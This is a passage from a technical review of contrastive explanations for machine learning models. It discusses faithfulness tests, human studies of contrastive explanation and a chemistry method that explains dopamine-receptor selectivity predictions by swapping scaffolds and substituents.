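- the method's settings, random seeds and computing budget, which Hinns and colleagues recommend disclosing so that others can repeat the procedure.

It should also be clear whether the comparison is with another class or another case. Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026) allow both kinds of question in *Rethinking Explanations*.

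A contrastive explanation should describe both cases using the same features. *Can You Tell the Difference?* (Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice got an interview and Bob didn't. If the two outcomes are explained separately, Alice got an interview because she had a journal article and led a research group, while Bob would have got one if his paper had been in a journal and he had received funding. Both explanations are true, but one mentions leadership and the other funding. Alice also had funding, so it is clearer to compare them directly and say that she had a journal article and funding, while Bob had neither.

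Hinns and colleagues stress that, even after full disclosure, repeating a procedure shows only that it can produce the reported explanation. The provider may still have discarded others. For attribution methods linear in the output, a provider can remove most of this doubt about the foil by publishing the credits for every class, so readers can work out the contrast with any foil themselves. This would be impractical for a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, but the applicant would need only 12 numbers to discover that she lost the analyst recommendation because of her gender.

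## Testing whether a contrastive explanation is faithful to the model

The job applicant's 12 numbers describe her program exactly, because the program only adds up fixed contributions. But for a neural network, an attribution method can return credits that add up correctly and still misdescribe the network, so researchers test the credits by changing the input and watching the output.

If a contrastive attribution is faithful, removing the features with large positive credits should lower the model's score for the fact relative to its score for this particular foil. Comparing those features with the words people would highlight doesn't test this, because it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

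### What a test has to measure

The ordinary deletion test removes the top-ranked features and records how far the fact's score falls. For a contrastive explanation, the relevant quantity is the fall in the gap between the fact's logit and the foil's. The two agree only if the foil's logit stays where it was. Suppose a biography contains the words "patients", which adds 4 to both the dentist and surgeon logits, "teeth", which adds 3 to dentist, and "surgery", which adds 1 to dentist and 3 to surgeon. The logits are 8 for dentist, 7 for surgeon and 0 for accountant. "Patients" ranks first when the foil is accountant, and "teeth" ranks first when it is surgeon. Removing each word has these effects:

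| Word removed | Ranks first against | Fall in dentist logit | Fall in dentist probability | Fall in gap to surgeon | Fall in gap to accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| patients | accountant | 4 | 1 point | 0 | 4 |
| teeth | surgeon | 3 | 61 points | 3 | 3 |

When the question is why the output is dentist rather than surgeon, a test on the dentist logit scores the explanation for accountant above the one for surgeon, 4 to 3, even though removing "patients" doesn't help surgeon catch up with dentist. A test on dentist's probability gives the right result here because nearly all the competition comes from surgeon, but it wrongly scores the surgeon explanation higher when the question is about accountant. Only a test on the gap between dentist and the named foil gives the right result for both questions.

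Recent evaluations still tend to score the fact alone. For example, *CASE*, the image method that removes evidence shared with confusable classes, tests faithfulness by removing the 5 per cent of the image with the most credit and recording the fall in confidence for the predicted class. That fall may reflect the intended contrast when the runner-up is a confusable class, but the test doesn't check whether the runner-up is one.

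*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also scores only the predicted class. It shows that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these criteria are comprehensiveness, the fall in the score when the highlighted features are removed, and sufficiency, the fall when only those features remain. Replacing the class's score with the difference between its logit and the foil's would make both criteria contrastive, but they could still disagree when features interact.

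Suppose a model adds 3 to the dentist logit if a text contains "teeth" or "molars", and no more if it contains both. In a text with both words, removing "teeth" changes nothing, so an explanation that highlights only "teeth" fails on comprehensiveness. Keeping only "teeth" preserves the full 3, so the same explanation scores perfectly on sufficiency. Shapley values would give each word 1.5. These add up to the drop of 3 from removing both words, but removing either word alone causes no drop. A fair test therefore has to remove groups of features as well as single ones.

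Another measure compares explanations with each other instead of with the model. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) computes the similarity between the heatmap for the predicted class and the heatmap for a random other class, and treats low similarity as good. This would expose a method that gives the same heatmap for "zebra" and "African elephant". But a method that drew a random heatmap for each class would also score well, so the measure can't replace a test of faithfulness, which the paper runs separately.

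### Deleting the top-ranked features

Tan and colleagues ran a deletion test on 60 of their language model failures, chosen at random. They ranked the input tokens by credit and masked them from the top until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice:

| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Cases in which the wrong token lost first place |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
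| CP-LRP, a related method | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Needing fewer than two tokens is impressive, since the inputs averaged 54 tokens on IFEval and over 12,000 on GAIA2. However, the test counts any move away from the wrong token as a "fix", even if the model switches to a third token that is just as wrong. In the travel itinerary where the model wrote a forbidden comma, switching to a semicolon would have counted as a fix, just like switching to the correct alternative, "and".

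Tan and colleagues also don't report what happens when they mask the same number of random tokens. If a model rarely saw text with missing tokens in training, masking any tokens can make its predictions less reliable, and this alone may change its top prediction. Measuring the logit difference wouldn't fully solve this, because unfamiliar input may also bring the logits closer together, which narrows the gap to every foil. The comparison between methods is more convincing because all three faced the same conditions.

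Tan and colleagues' two further reasons for preferring AttnLRP are not evidence of faithfulness. The first is that AttnLRP concentrated 52 per cent of the credit on ten content tokens, compared with 44 per cent for the gradient method, but a method can concentrate credit on the wrong tokens. The second is that, in the itinerary prompt, the gradient method gave more credit to "Japan" and "Shakespearean", which they call largely irrelevant, than to "not allowed" and "commas". But the request for Shakespearean style may have pushed the model towards a comma.

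Conti and colleagues, who studied gendered words in speech translation, tested whether the output changes specifically to the foil. They removed the most important parts of the audio step by step and recorded the *flip rate*, which is how often the model switched from the original word to the foil, and *coverage*, which is how often it still produced either word. If coverage falls sharply, the deletion has damaged the translation in general instead of changing the choice of gender. The test can still give a faithful explanation of a masculine form a poor score, since the audio may contain no masculine cue to remove.

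Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, put both classes into a single score. They define *contrastive faithfulness* as how well an explanation reveals the evidence that a model uses to tell classes apart. As they delete pixels in order of credit, they track:

score = p(fact) × [1 − p(foils)]

Deleting the pixels that a faithful explanation highlights should make this score fall quickly. One contrastive method, tested by its developers, groups the classes that a model tends to confuse, such as cello and violin, and contrasts each class with the others in its group. In one photograph, deleting the 2,377 pixels that favoured cello over violin lowered the score by 0.51. The ordinary heatmap for cello highlighted 12,402 pixels, and its result was 0.31 after a penalty for highlighting so many. Across 10,000 photographs and two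 networks, the contrastive method also beat ordinary heatmaps on average.

But this score can fall even when the choice between the two classes hasn't changed. If cello has a probability of 60 per cent and violin 30 per cent, the score is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If deleting some shared evidence halves both probabilities, the score drops to 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.26, although cello is still twice as probable as violin. The logit difference would correctly stay the same.

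### Keeping only the evidence for or against a class

In the first of two tests of their weighted contrast, Wang and Wang nudged the pixels of 50,000 photographs in the direction each explanation marked as favourable to the target class. Across nine networks, nudges based on the weighted contrast raised the class's probability and the model's accuracy the most. Nudges based on the ordinary gradient mainly raised the class's logit, and the increases didn't match the changes in probability or accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. These results are direct evidence that the fact's logit is the wrong thing to measure.

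Their other experiment used photographs in which the second most probable class had a probability above 10 per cent. For each of the top two classes, Wang and Wang kept only the regions with positive credit, or only those with negative credit, and blurred the rest. They then measured that class's share of the two classes' combined probability, the same quantity that the contrastive shift uses. For GradCAM on bird photographs, the average shares were:

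| Class | Original photograph | Positive regions, ordinary | Positive regions, weighted | Negative regions, ordinary | Negative regions, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 71.0% | 75.2% | 84.5% | 44.0% | 24.8% |
| Second | 29.0% | 40.6% | 77.6% | 41.8% | 13.7% |

In the second row, the second class ended up with about 41 per cent under the ordinary explanation, whether Wang and Wang kept the regions that supposedly supported it or those that supposedly counted against it. The ordinary heatmap therefore barely separated the evidence for one bird from the evidence for the other, whereas the weighted one separated it clearly.

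A half-blurred photograph is unlike the training images, so the result might depend on the blurring. Wang and Wang repeated the test with black and with the average colour instead of blur. Under the weighted explanation, the second class's share was again 76 to 77 per cent with the positive regions and 14 to 15 per cent with the negative ones. All three fillings are unnatural, but they are unlikely to all favour the weighted contrast by accident.

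Eriksson and colleagues also object that the weighted contrast explains a probability and the tests measure probabilities, so it is "very expected" to outperform a method that explains logits. This is partly right. The weighted heatmap could still have failed, because gradients describe the effect of tiny changes and blurring much of a picture is a large change. But the ordinary heatmap was never meant to explain the choice between two classes, so outperforming it is weak evidence of faithfulness.

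The advantage also shrank when Eriksson and colleagues tested photographs whose second class had a probability below 10 per cent. The top class's share started at 98.5 per cent, and keeping only the positive regions left it at about 98 per cent with either explanation. Keeping the negative regions lowered it to 44 per cent with the ordinary explanation and 35 per cent with the weighted one. The positive half of this test is not very informative, because a share of 98.5 per cent has almost no room to rise, whereas a logit difference has no upper limit.

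### Planting a word that separates one class from the rest

In all these tests, nobody knows in advance which features the model uses. Jacovi and colleagues solved this by planting a feature, a word added to the start of every hypothesis in a collection of sentence pairs. In one version, the word was "Indeed" if the label was "entailment" and "Though" if it was "contradiction" or "neutral". A model trained on the altered pairs reached over 97 per cent accuracy, compared with about 90 per cent for one trained on the original text, so it clearly used the planted word.

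The word "though" separates contradiction from entailment but not from neutral. A faithful explanation should therefore rank it first when the fact is contradiction and the foil is entailment, but not when the foil is neutral. An explanation without a foil gives the same ranking in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, Jacovi and colleagues masked each word of the hypothesis in turn and ranked the words by contrastive shift. They repeated the experiment with each of the three labels as the marked class. In 96.1 to 98.5 per cent of cases, the planted word ranked first if it should have and lower if it should not. They had masked the planted word in 10 per cent of the training examples to make sure that the model could handle masked text.

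They then fixed the planted word and compared foils, with these contrastive shifts:

| Class marked by the planted word | Fact | Shift when the foil is the marked class | Shift when the foil is the remaining class |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | contradiction | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| entailment | neutral | 0.101 | 0.002 |
| contradiction | entailment | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| contradiction | neutral | 0.067 | 0.003 |
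| neutral | entailment | 0.106 | 0.007 |
| neutral | contradiction | 0.079 | 0.007 |

The marked class had the larger shift every time, by a factor of 3 to 60. The shifts are small for such a reliable clue, probably because the rest of the sentence was usually still enough to identify the right answer without the word.

This is strong evidence that the method can find a clue that matters for one foil and not another. But the test was easy, since a single word in a fixed position gave the answer. It doesn't show that the method would correctly divide credit among many weak clues, which most real texts contain.

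### Grammar as an answer key

Grammar provides a ready-made answer key without any retraining. Ferrando and colleagues used it to compare their method, ALTI-Logit, with contrastive versions of erasure, gradient norm and gradient × input. They used nine of the BLiMP sets and added two harder kinds of sentence. In one, nouns of the opposite number stand between the subject and the verb. In the other, the model has to complete a sentence such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to" with "Evelyn" rather than "Lee". These are some of the mean reciprocal ranks for the smallest GPT-2 model, where 1 means that the method always ranked the marked word first:

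| Choice to explain | Average distance to the marked word, in tokens | Random | Erasure | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karla could listen to *herself* / *himself* | 3.2 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Eva has scared these *children* / *child* | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Even Danielle *also* / *ever* leaves | 3.2 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
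| Verb form, with nouns in between | 16.4 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Lee gave a grape to *Evelyn* / *Lee* | 14.9 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

ALTI-Logit did best in most sets, especially when the marked word was far away. But gradient norm did best in two of the BLiMP sets, and in one of those, the sentences with "even", ALTI-Logit did worse than random numbers. For nouns after "this" or "these", a simpler version of ALTI-Logit that doesn't track how the layers mix information from different words did better than the full one.

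A low score could mean that the model didn't rely on the marked word or that the method failed to detect that it did. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two BLiMP sets for this reason. In "Many people have", the model could choose "have" because of "many" or because of "people". Similarly, in the sentence about Lee and Evelyn, a model might rely on the second "Lee", which also counts against repeating that name.

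Comparing methods on the same model ensures that differences between their scores come from the methods. But a higher score indicates a more faithful method only if the model uses the marked word. Ferrando and colleagues found that the marked words contributed more to the logit difference when the model predicted the right form than when it predicted the wrong one. This suggests that the model does use them, but they measured the contributions with ALTI-Logit, the method under test. An independent check would be to change "report" to "reports" in "A report about the Impressionists has" and see whether the model switches to "have".

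### Swapping the foil

Most of these comparisons set a contrastive explanation against one without a foil. A stricter test would compare two contrastive explanations of the same prediction that differ only in their foil:

1. Choose an input and two foils, A and B, and use the same method to explain the fact against each.
2. Remove the top-ranked features from the explanation for A. Record how far the gap to A and the gap to B fall.
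3. Restore the input and remove the same number of top-ranked features from the explanation for B. Record both falls again.
4. Check that the gap to A fell further in step 2, and the gap to B fell further in step 3.

The biography at the start of this section passes the test. Removing "teeth", the top word against surgeon, narrows the gap to surgeon by 3, while removing "patients" leaves it unchanged. Removing "patients", the top word against accountant, narrows the gap to accountant by 4, while removing "teeth" narrows it by 3. For surgeon, removing the top word narrows the gap by 3 more than removing the other word does, and for accountant by 1 more, a total of 4.

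This total has a useful property. Let f, a and b be the falls in the logits of the fact, A and B in step 2, and f′, a′ and b′ the falls in step 3. Then:

total = [(f − a) − (f′ − a′)] + [(f′ − b′) − (f − b)] = (b − a) + (a′ − b′)

The fact's logit cancels out, so a method can't get a high total just by finding strong evidence for the fact. Damage that lowers all the logits equally also cancels out.

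The test needs foils that require different evidence. If both explanations have the same top-ranked features, the total is zero whether or not they are faithful. This would be a problem for the language model failures, where changing the alternative token left most of the highest positive scores in place. One solution is to use all the credits instead of the top few. We could remove many random groups of features and check whether the credits against A predict the changes in the gap to A better than the credits against B do. Removing groups would also show where interactions between features make the credits fail to predict these changes.

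Xie and colleagues ran roughly half of this test. They compared heatmaps that contrast a class with all the other top classes against heatmaps that contrast it only with its own group, and scored both on the contrast within the group. The within-group heatmaps scored better, but they were also restricted to the part of the image that supported the whole group, so the foil may not explain the entire advantage. They did not report the reverse comparison, which would score both on the contrast with all the other top classes.

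Jacovi and colleagues' planted-word experiment also comes close to a full swap of explanations between foils, because the correct answer changed with the foil while the text and the fact stayed the same. But they tracked one known word and didn't exchange whole explanations. Visser and colleagues removed concepts from an image classifier and compared a contrastive ranking with a ranking for the fact alone, so we can't tell whether the advantage came from having the right foil or would have appeared with any similar one. A full swap between named foils would take little extra work to add to any of these experiments.

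### Counterfactuals that succeed by construction

Deletion tests are of little use for counterfactuals, which change the model's output by construction. That change doesn't show which parts of the original input the model relied on. For example, adding "audit" to the dentist's biography doesn't show which of the existing words supported the prediction "dentist".

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar problem in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. Some text classifiers have one component that selects words and another that predicts the class from them. Researchers usually call the selected words a faithful explanation because the second component receives no other input. But the first component could determine the class itself and encode it in its selection, for example by choosing words near the start for one class and near the end for another.

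To test this, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict such models' decisions from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. They were right 35 to 42 per cent of the time on news stories with four topics, where guessing would give 25 per cent, and 54 to 69 per cent of the time on film reviews, where guessing would give 50. This doesn't prove that the models used the pattern of positions, but nothing in their design prevented it. Similarly, if a procedure for generating counterfactuals guarantees that they have a certain property, that property isn't evidence about the model's reasons.

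A more informative test would split each edit into a removal and an insertion. In the film review whose rating changed from 7/10 to 4/10, one could first mask the rating and measure the gap between "positive" and "negative", then insert the new rating and measure the gap again. If the gap narrows a lot at the first step, the model was relying on the original rating. If it narrows only at the second, the edit worked mainly by adding evidence for the foil. For edits that change many words, one could also undo each change in turn to see which were necessary.

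Language models can also state what a rejected option lacked, but such a statement isn't guaranteed to be true. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) tests the statement by supplying the missing quality and asking the model again. If the model still rejects the candidate, the stated reason was at best incomplete. An earlier test, which the paper attributes to Atanasova and colleagues, instead inserts a reason that changes the model's prediction and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it.

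## Whether people explain by contrast and are helped by it

Eberle and colleagues asked people which words in a biography showed the person's medical occupation. The participants chose no gendered words, although the models' explanations often ranked such words highly. Leaving gendered words out of an explanation would make it more plausible, but less faithful if the model relied on them.

Tests of faithfulness therefore can't settle two common claims about people. One is that people explain things by contrast, which should make contrastive explanations seem more natural to them. The other is that contrastive explanations help people predict what a model will do.

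### Marking words with and without a foil

Eberle and colleagues tested the claim about how people explain, using four datasets and three attribution methods (layer-wise relevance propagation, gradient × input and gradient norm):

| Dataset | Classes | Models | Human highlights | Correlation between plain and contrastive model explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, film reviews | 2 | 1 | without a foil | above 0.99 |
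| DynaSent, sentences with a sentiment | 2 | 1 | without a foil | above 0.99 |
| Biographies, medical occupations | 5 | 9 | with and without a foil | 0.38 to 0.93 |
| DBpedia Animals, articles on species | 8 | 9 | none | 0.54 to 0.99 |

They collected new highlights for 100 of the biographies. One version of the question was why the text described the person as, say, a surgeon. The other was why it described the person as a surgeon rather than a physician. Three people answered each version for each biography, and a word counted as highlighted if most of them marked it.

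People marked about eight words on average without a foil and four with one. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" and "Otolaryngology" only when the question named no foil.

Eberle and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the two versions of the question ranged from 0.4 for physicians to 0.73 for dentists, similar to the agreement among people who had answered the same version. They concluded that people choose much the same words with or without a foil, though more selectively with one, and that people "do not necessarily explain in a contrastive manner".

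### Why similar agreement can hide a large change

Suppose people mark 8 words of a 60-word biography when there is no foil, and only 4 of those 8 when there is one. The foil has halved the explanation, but the two sets still agree on 56 of the 60 words, because 4 words are in both and 52 are in neither. Chance alone would give agreement on about 49, so kappa is (56 − 49) / (60 − 49), or about 0.63. Two people who each marked 8 words in answer to the same question would have a kappa of 0.57 if they shared 5 words and 0.71 if they shared 6.

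Similar kappas are therefore weak evidence that the foil made no difference. The contrastive account predicts the drop from eight words to four, since a foil should remove shared evidence.

However, Eberle and colleagues told people who had a foil to leave out any words that fitted it, which may have caused some of that drop. They also selected these people through a pilot with five easy biographies and excluded those who agreed poorly with the others. The experiment shows that people can explain by contrast when told how, but not that they do it by default.

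It is also a poor test of the opposite view. People given no foil were asked for every word that was evidence of the occupation, which discourages them from being selective. Their instructions also listed the five possible occupations, so they may have had the other four in mind.

The comparison with the models has a similar limitation. For each biography, Eberle and colleagues took as many of a model's top-ranked words as people had marked, so a contrastive explanation couldn't do better by being shorter. Plain and contrastive explanations matched the human highlights about equally well, differing by at most 0.06 in kappa. This was almost inevitable for RoBERTa, because its two rankings were nearly the same. The result for T5 is more informative, because the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.48 in the model size that was compared with people.

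In the sentiment tasks, plain and contrastive explanations picked out nearly the same words (kappa 0.99), as expected with only two classes. Both matched people's highlights only moderately (0.46 for SST2 and 0.41 for DynaSent).

### Contrasts that people make or assume unprompted

Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021), in *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, give better evidence of what people do without instructions. They asked 10 people to answer 100 commonsense questions and explain their reasoning in any form they liked. One question was about someone with a bag of peanuts and raisins who wanted the sweeter snack. A typical explanation is that peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet.

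People explicitly contrasted the two answers in 76 per cent of the questions of this type, and in 64 per cent of a set of practical questions, such as how to get strong hamstrings. But each question came with two possible answers, so people were already given the foil.

When a question doesn't include the foil, the listener has to infer it. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people do this with 200 participants and 15 short stories. In one story, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. One group of participants chose which of three contrasts the questioner had in mind. Three other groups judged the alternatives in different ways, and Besch and Gerstenberg calculated how well each judgement predicted the chosen foil:

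| Question about the alternatives | Correlation with the chosen foil |
|---|---|
| What could happen next? (asked before the outcome) | 0.58 |
| What is closest to what happened? | 0.62 |
| What could have happened instead? | 0.82 |

People seem to reconsider what was likely once they know the outcome. In one version of a story, Frank wants cooler air and the room has air conditioning. When readers learn that Sally opened the window, they can infer that she wanted to cool the room, so it is natural to ask why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. The most similar alternative, which some explanation methods use as the foil, is therefore not always a safe guess.

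Participants had to choose one of three contrasts, so the study doesn't show that people always have one in mind. Language models differed in how well they guessed the participants' choices. Llama 3.1 70B picked the most common human answer for 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2 for 10, and two smaller models for 6 and 5. Random guessing would average 5.

### Predicting a language model's next word

Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive explanations help people predict a model's output. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, such as "herself" and "himself", and said which one GPT-2 had preferred. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of 10 word pairs, which gave 4,000 judgements in total. All 40 sentences for a pair came with the same type of explanation, or with none. GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word in half of the sentences,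 so students couldn't do well just by picking the correct word.

| Explanation | Students' accuracy | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient × input, fact alone | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, fact alone | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
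| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Naming the foil raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points with either method. If each row covers 800 judgements, that is 12 or 13 more correct answers. The estimated effect was also 1.5 points in a statistical model that allowed for differences between students and word pairs, with a p-value of 0.050, the usual threshold for significance. With only ten students, a few people or word pairs could account for much of a difference this small.

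The students did little better than chance when GPT-2 was wrong, whatever explanation they had. People most need an explanation then, because they can't predict the output from their own knowledge of English. The contrastive versions raised accuracy in these cases by 2.5 and 5 points, but only to 52 per cent. The students were also specialists, and people who have never seen an attribution might benefit less.

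When explanations produced by erasure were contrastive, the share that students rated useful rose by 18 points, but accuracy rose by only 1.5. People's own ratings could therefore greatly overstate how much an explanation helped them.

The display could also reveal the answer. It explained the word that GPT-2 had actually chosen, with red for words that supported it and blue for words that counted against it. Swapping fact and foil reverses the sign of every contrastive score in this study, so the colours carry information about which word GPT-2 chose. For example, if the sentence begins "Katherine can't help" and a contrastive explanation shows "Katherine" in red, GPT-2 probably chose "herself". If "Katherine" is blue, it probably chose "himself".

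Yin and Neubig considered whether the highlighted words could reveal the output, but thought they didn't do so easily. The low accuracy suggests that students rarely decoded the colours. But the example screen in the paper shows the student that an answer was correct, and students could gradually learn from such feedback which colour patterns went with which word. The study therefore measures how well people can read an explanation of an existing output, which is easier than predicting a new one.

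More recent studies of other kinds of explanation avoid this problem. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) explains a model's answer to one question and tests predictions of its answer to a different question about the same text. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar test with human participants and tells them to predict the model's answer, not to give their own. Participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) learned to predict a classifier's output from heatmaps, with feedback during training but not during the test.

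Contrastive explanations could be tested in a similar way. Researchers could show participants why a model labelled a biography "dentist" rather than "surgeon", then ask them to predict the model's output after the word "surgery" is deleted. Giving other participants "accountant" as the foil would show whether people need the right foil or whether any contrast helps as much.

### Helpfulness and trust

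Other studies measure whether people find contrastive explanations helpful or trust the system more when given them. Paranjape and colleagues had a language model write explanations by filling gaps in templates such as "P are … while Q are …", and a second model used these explanations to choose an answer. They compared them with explanations from self-talk, an earlier method in which a model answers its own clarifying questions. For questions like the one about raisins, crowd workers judged 43 per cent of the contrastive explanations helpful, compared with 23 per cent for self-talk. For practical questions, the figures were 33 and 28 per cent.

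The workers knew the correct answer and judged whether the explanation supported it, so their judgements measured how plausible the explanations were, not whether the workers could predict the model's answers. They considered only about 40 per cent of the contrastive explanations factually correct. The sample also favoured the contrastive system, because it came from questions that this system answered correctly and a model without explanations got wrong.

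Paranjape and colleagues also checked whether the second model used the contrast. They swapped the two answers in each explanation so that the explanation supported the wrong one. In one test on questions like the one about raisins, accuracy was 54.8 per cent without explanations, 59.2 per cent with them and 56.2 per cent after the swap. The drop after the swap suggests that the direction of the contrast mattered. But a model that relied mainly on that direction should have done worse with swapped explanations than with none, so some of the benefit probably came from the extra text.

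In Winikoff's survey, people read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. Among the 104 people in the analysis, median trust on a five-point scale was half a point higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones for both systems. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation, and in two of the six scenarios, full explanations made people less confident that the system had acted correctly. Contrastive explanations may have an advantage only because they avoid the harm done by long ones.

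People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full explanation in two, with no clear preference in the others. They reported better understanding with the contrastive explanation in only one scenario (p = 0.04). Even if the type of explanation made no difference, six independent tests would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time.

Preferences also vary with the audience. Clinicians in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* commented more favourably on feature attributions than on counterfactuals or rules, and 30 of 39 wanted to see only the few most important features. A contrastive attribution could provide that short list, but the study doesn't show whether clinicians would want a foil.

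### Learning the task and learning the model

The exercise-recommendation experiment by Buçinca and colleagues tested whether people became better at the task themselves. In the final test, people who had seen contrastive explanations with a predicted foil scored 47 per cent, significantly more than the 39 per cent scored by people who had seen ordinary explanations of the AI's choice. People who had never had AI help scored 32 per cent. The test had five questions, so the contrastive group's advantage over the ordinary-explanation group averaged about 0.4 of a question.

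Contrastive explanations didn't help people notice the AI's mistakes. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people followed it 58 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation. The choice of foil may partly explain this, because in those cases the foil was an even worse exercise than the AI's suggestion, which can make the suggestion look good by comparison. Buçinca and colleagues suggest testing foils that are better than the AI's suggestion.

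For comparisons between inputs, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports that counterfactuals with a single new value for each feature didn't significantly improve people's understanding of a model. Counterfactuals that gave a range of values did, compared with no explanation. A range, such as a petal width between 0.8 and 1.7 cm, shows more of the model's rule than a single value does. But people who understood individual predictions better couldn't necessarily reproduce the AI's decisions themselves.

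## Molecules: comparing a compound with its close relatives

Medicinal chemists often learn how a compound works by comparing it with others that differ in one place. If replacing one group of atoms makes a drug candidate inactive, that group probably mattered. Several research teams explain machine learning models in much the same way, by giving the model a compound and some close relatives and looking for the differences that change the model's output.

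The relatives used for comparison have to be plausible molecules. A sentence usually stays readable after losing a word, but deleting an atom can leave a structure that couldn't exist. Methods for chemistry therefore tend to replace parts of a molecule instead of removing them.

Chemists divide a typical drug molecule into its *scaffold*, which is the rings and the chains that link them, and its *substituents*, the groups attached to the scaffold. Many models receive the molecule as a *fingerprint*, a list of yes-or-no features that record which small arrangements of atoms it contains. Chemists want to predict properties such as *selectivity*. A compound is selective for a receptor, a protein it binds to in the body, if it acts much more strongly on that receptor than on similar ones. Drugs that also act on similar receptors can have unwanted effects.

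### Swapping scaffolds and substituents

Lamens and Bajorath (2025), in *Contrastive explanations for machine learning predictions in chemistry*, adapted the contrastive shift to molecules. Their method, MolCE, has four steps:

1. Split the compound into its scaffold and substituents.
2. Make new compounds by changing the substituents. The replacements come from the other compounds in the dataset. If there are two substituents, the method keeps one and changes the other, then does the reverse.
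3. Make more compounds by keeping the substituents and changing the scaffold.
4. Run the model on every new compound and rank the compounds by contrastive shift.

To find replacement scaffolds, Lamens and Bajorath extracted 658,659 scaffolds from about 1.1 million known compounds. They simplified each one by turning every atom into carbon, making every bond single and removing the atoms of the linking chains. This left 43,899 basic shapes. A scaffold can replace another only if both have the same basic shape and their numbers of atoms differ by at most 15 per cent, so a scaffold with 20 atoms can be replaced only by one with 17 to 23.

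The paper calls the new compounds "foils" and the alternative prediction the "foil class." This report calls the new compounds comparison inputs and uses "foil" only for the alternative class. The distinction matters because one can rank the same new compounds against several different foils.

### One swap, two foils

Suppose a model sorts compounds into non-selective, D2-selective and D4-selective, where D2 and D4 are two dopamine receptors. It labels a compound "non-selective", and we try three swaps:

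| Swap | Non-selective | D2-selective | D4-selective | Shift against D2 | Shift against D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | | |
| A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.179 | 0.179 |

Before any swap, the fact's share of the combined probability of fact and foil is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 against either foil. After swap A, it is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 against D2 and 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 against D4, so the shifts are 0.375 and 0.15. The probability of D4-selective hasn't changed, so the shift of 0.15 comes entirely from the fall in the probability of non-selective.

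The ranking of the swaps depends on the foil. Swap A ranks first against D2 and last against D4, and the order is reversed for swap B. The model still labels the compound "non-selective" after swap C, yet swap C ranks second both times, ahead of a swap that changes the output.

Swap C also shows that a comparison input in MolCE doesn't have to be a counterfactual. In this example, the foil overtakes the fact only if the shift exceeds 0.25. If the fact's share had started at 0.95, the shift would have to exceed 0.45. So a shift reported without the starting probabilities doesn't show whether the model changed its prediction.

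### The dopamine receptor data

Lamens and Bajorath tested MolCE on compounds that block the receptors D2, D3 and D4. These receptors are very similar but have different medical roles. Antipsychotic drugs act mainly on D2 and often cause movement and hormonal problems, while D4 is a possible target for treating schizophrenia and the effects of opioid use.

They counted a compound as selective if it was at least 100 times as potent on one receptor of a pair as on the other, and as non-selective if the difference was at most tenfold. Compounds in between belonged to neither group. This gave two small datasets:

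| Receptor pair | Non-selective | Selective for the first receptor | D4-selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2 and D4 | 735 | 29 | 230 |
| D3 and D4 | 142 | 18 | 37 |

For each dataset, they trained random forests that compensate for unequal class sizes, using fingerprints as input. They repeated this ten times with different random splits, each time training on 70 per cent of the compounds and testing on the rest. Only 18 compounds were D3-selective, so each model was trained on about 13 of them and tested on about 5.

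The models were right about 80 per cent of the time. When they got a selective compound wrong, they mostly labelled it "non-selective" and seldom confused the two kinds of selectivity. Lamens and Bajorath chose a task with little data because that is usual in selectivity prediction. But with so few examples, an explanation may reflect which compounds chemists happened to make.

### Which parts favoured which receptor

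Most swaps hardly changed the predictions. Scaffold swaps had larger effects than substituent swaps. Their extreme shifts were 0.46 to 0.83, while shifts from substituent swaps ranged from −0.33 to 0.41. Lamens and Bajorath attribute the many small effects of scaffold swaps to the similarity of the replacements, which makes the few large effects more informative.

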